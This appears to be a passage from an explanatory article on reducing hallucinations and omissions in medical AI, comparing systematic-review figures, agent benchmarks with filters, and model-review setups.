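If a model makes 100 severe errors and 80 are omissions, a perfect check of its claims can catch at most 20. A check with 80% sensitivity would catch 16. Deleting a doubtful claim can also create an omission if the claim was a recommendation the patient needed.

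As a baseline, Wu and colleagues also scored a plan to do nothing. It could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. Claim-by-claim checks would miss this harm because a blank answer contains no false statements.

The rates depend on how much an answer is expected to cover. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and the grading model often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. A doctor might fill in those gaps automatically. The rates therefore describe what could happen if someone followed an answer as a complete plan, not how many patients would be harmed.

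Omissions also limited what physicians gained from AI. In a randomized study, 101 physicians each wrote management plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI. But those who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Plans that combined all of its recommendations with the physicians' own would have scored higher than either set alone.

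The scoring may have favoured the models somewhat. Eight language models generated the original list of actions, so it might have omitted good ideas that only a physician would have had. Physicians reviewed the list, but mainly to remove implausible actions. Any omissions could affect the comparison between physicians and models more than the comparison between physicians with and without AI.

### Why the reviews' percentages do not transfer

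*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a 2026 systematic review, lists hallucination reductions of 30% to 50% for retrieval and 20% to 35% for self-reflection, which includes self-verification. It covers 44 studies published up to April 2025, 11 of which the reviewers rated high quality. Most of the studies reported qualitative results, and the reviewers did not attempt a meta-analysis because designs and measures differed too much. The ranges show what some studies found and are not estimates of what a hospital should expect.

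Some of the ranges also mix different measures. The review's table lists the 20% to 35% as a reduction in hallucinations, but its text lists it as an improvement in factual accuracy. For a model that is right 70% of the time, a 20% reduction in errors gives an accuracy of 76%, while a 20% improvement in accuracy gives 84%. For human review, the table lists 85% to 95% as a reduction in hallucinations, but the text gives the same figures as overall accuracy. The review also lists better accuracy as a result of Gilson and colleagues' eye-disease system, although the system's accuracy score fell.

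*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, the 2026 scoping review, was more cautious. Only five of its 21 sources were empirical, and it reported their results separately. The results measure different things, so an average would have no clear meaning. One study found that a urology system with retrieval gave better responses than a baseline model in 88.5% of cases. Another reported 70% fewer hallucinations when a model judge checked study advice for students. A third compared eight systems on pharmacy problems and found that 75% of the systems overlooked contraindications.

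Even a well-measured reduction in errors may not carry over to another model. A stronger model makes fewer errors, so a method has fewer to correct and more right answers that it could make wrong. The causes of the errors may also differ. Suppose retrieval corrects three-quarters of the errors that come from missing facts. If an older model makes 300 errors and 200 come from missing facts, retrieval corrects half of all its errors. If a newer model makes 50 errors and only 10 come from missing facts, retrieval corrects about 15%.

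These numbers are invented, but real results vary just as widely. Retrieval cut hallucinations by about 90% on questions about the German cancer guideline but lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on general medical questions.

### What each added method contributes

Combining methods can catch more errors, but it can also raise many more false alarms. Suppose two checks each flag 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, flagging an answer when either check flags it catches 48 errors but flags 390 answers in total. Requiring both checks to flag it reduces the total to 70 but catches only 32 errors. If the checks tended to miss the same errors, the first rule would catch fewer than 48.

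The systematic review reports that combined methods generally did better than single ones. In one example, retrieval plus a check on low-confidence statements cut hallucinations by 40% to 60%. But the review notes that few studies compared different combinations, so it is rarely clear which part of a combination reduced the hallucinations.

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested OpenManus, a system in which a language model works through a task in steps, on simulated consultations. The system sometimes invented patient statements or test results, which a filter based on another model, Llama 4, was meant to block. The study then tested two extended versions, MedAssist and MedAssist with tools.

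| Version | Hallucinations made | Blocked by the filter | Left | Consultations in which they affected the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | 728 | 532 | 196 | 69.6% |
| With MedAssist | 512 | 399 | 113 | 43.5% |
| With MedAssist and tools | 461 | 367 | 94 | 36.0% |

The filter blocked 73% of the original system's hallucinations, and the two extensions reduced the number made by 37%. Together, the filter and extensions left 87% fewer hallucinations than the original system had made. The filter blocked 80% of the final version's hallucinations, so improving the system did not make its remaining errors harder to catch, unlike chain-of-thought prompting in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Hallucinations still affected the diagnosis in more than a third of the consultations.

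Other studies test systems only as a whole. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compared a multi-agent stroke system with a single model. The system's average hallucination rate was 20.6%, compared with 33.6% for the single model, and its omission rate was 24.5%, compared with 38.5%. The lower omission rate is encouraging, given the NOHARM results, but the comparison doesn't show which agents produced the improvements or whether a simpler system would have done as well.

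Some combinations of models and methods make answers worse. In the NOHARM tests, having one model review another's plan did not always improve on the best single model, and the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review. Review by a different model beat self-review by an average of 2.6 points on a score that combined omissions and harmful recommendations. Wu and colleagues also found that a prompt asking for complete recommendations raised the scores of general-purpose models but lowered those of the clinical search tools, probably because their developers had already given them tailored instructions.
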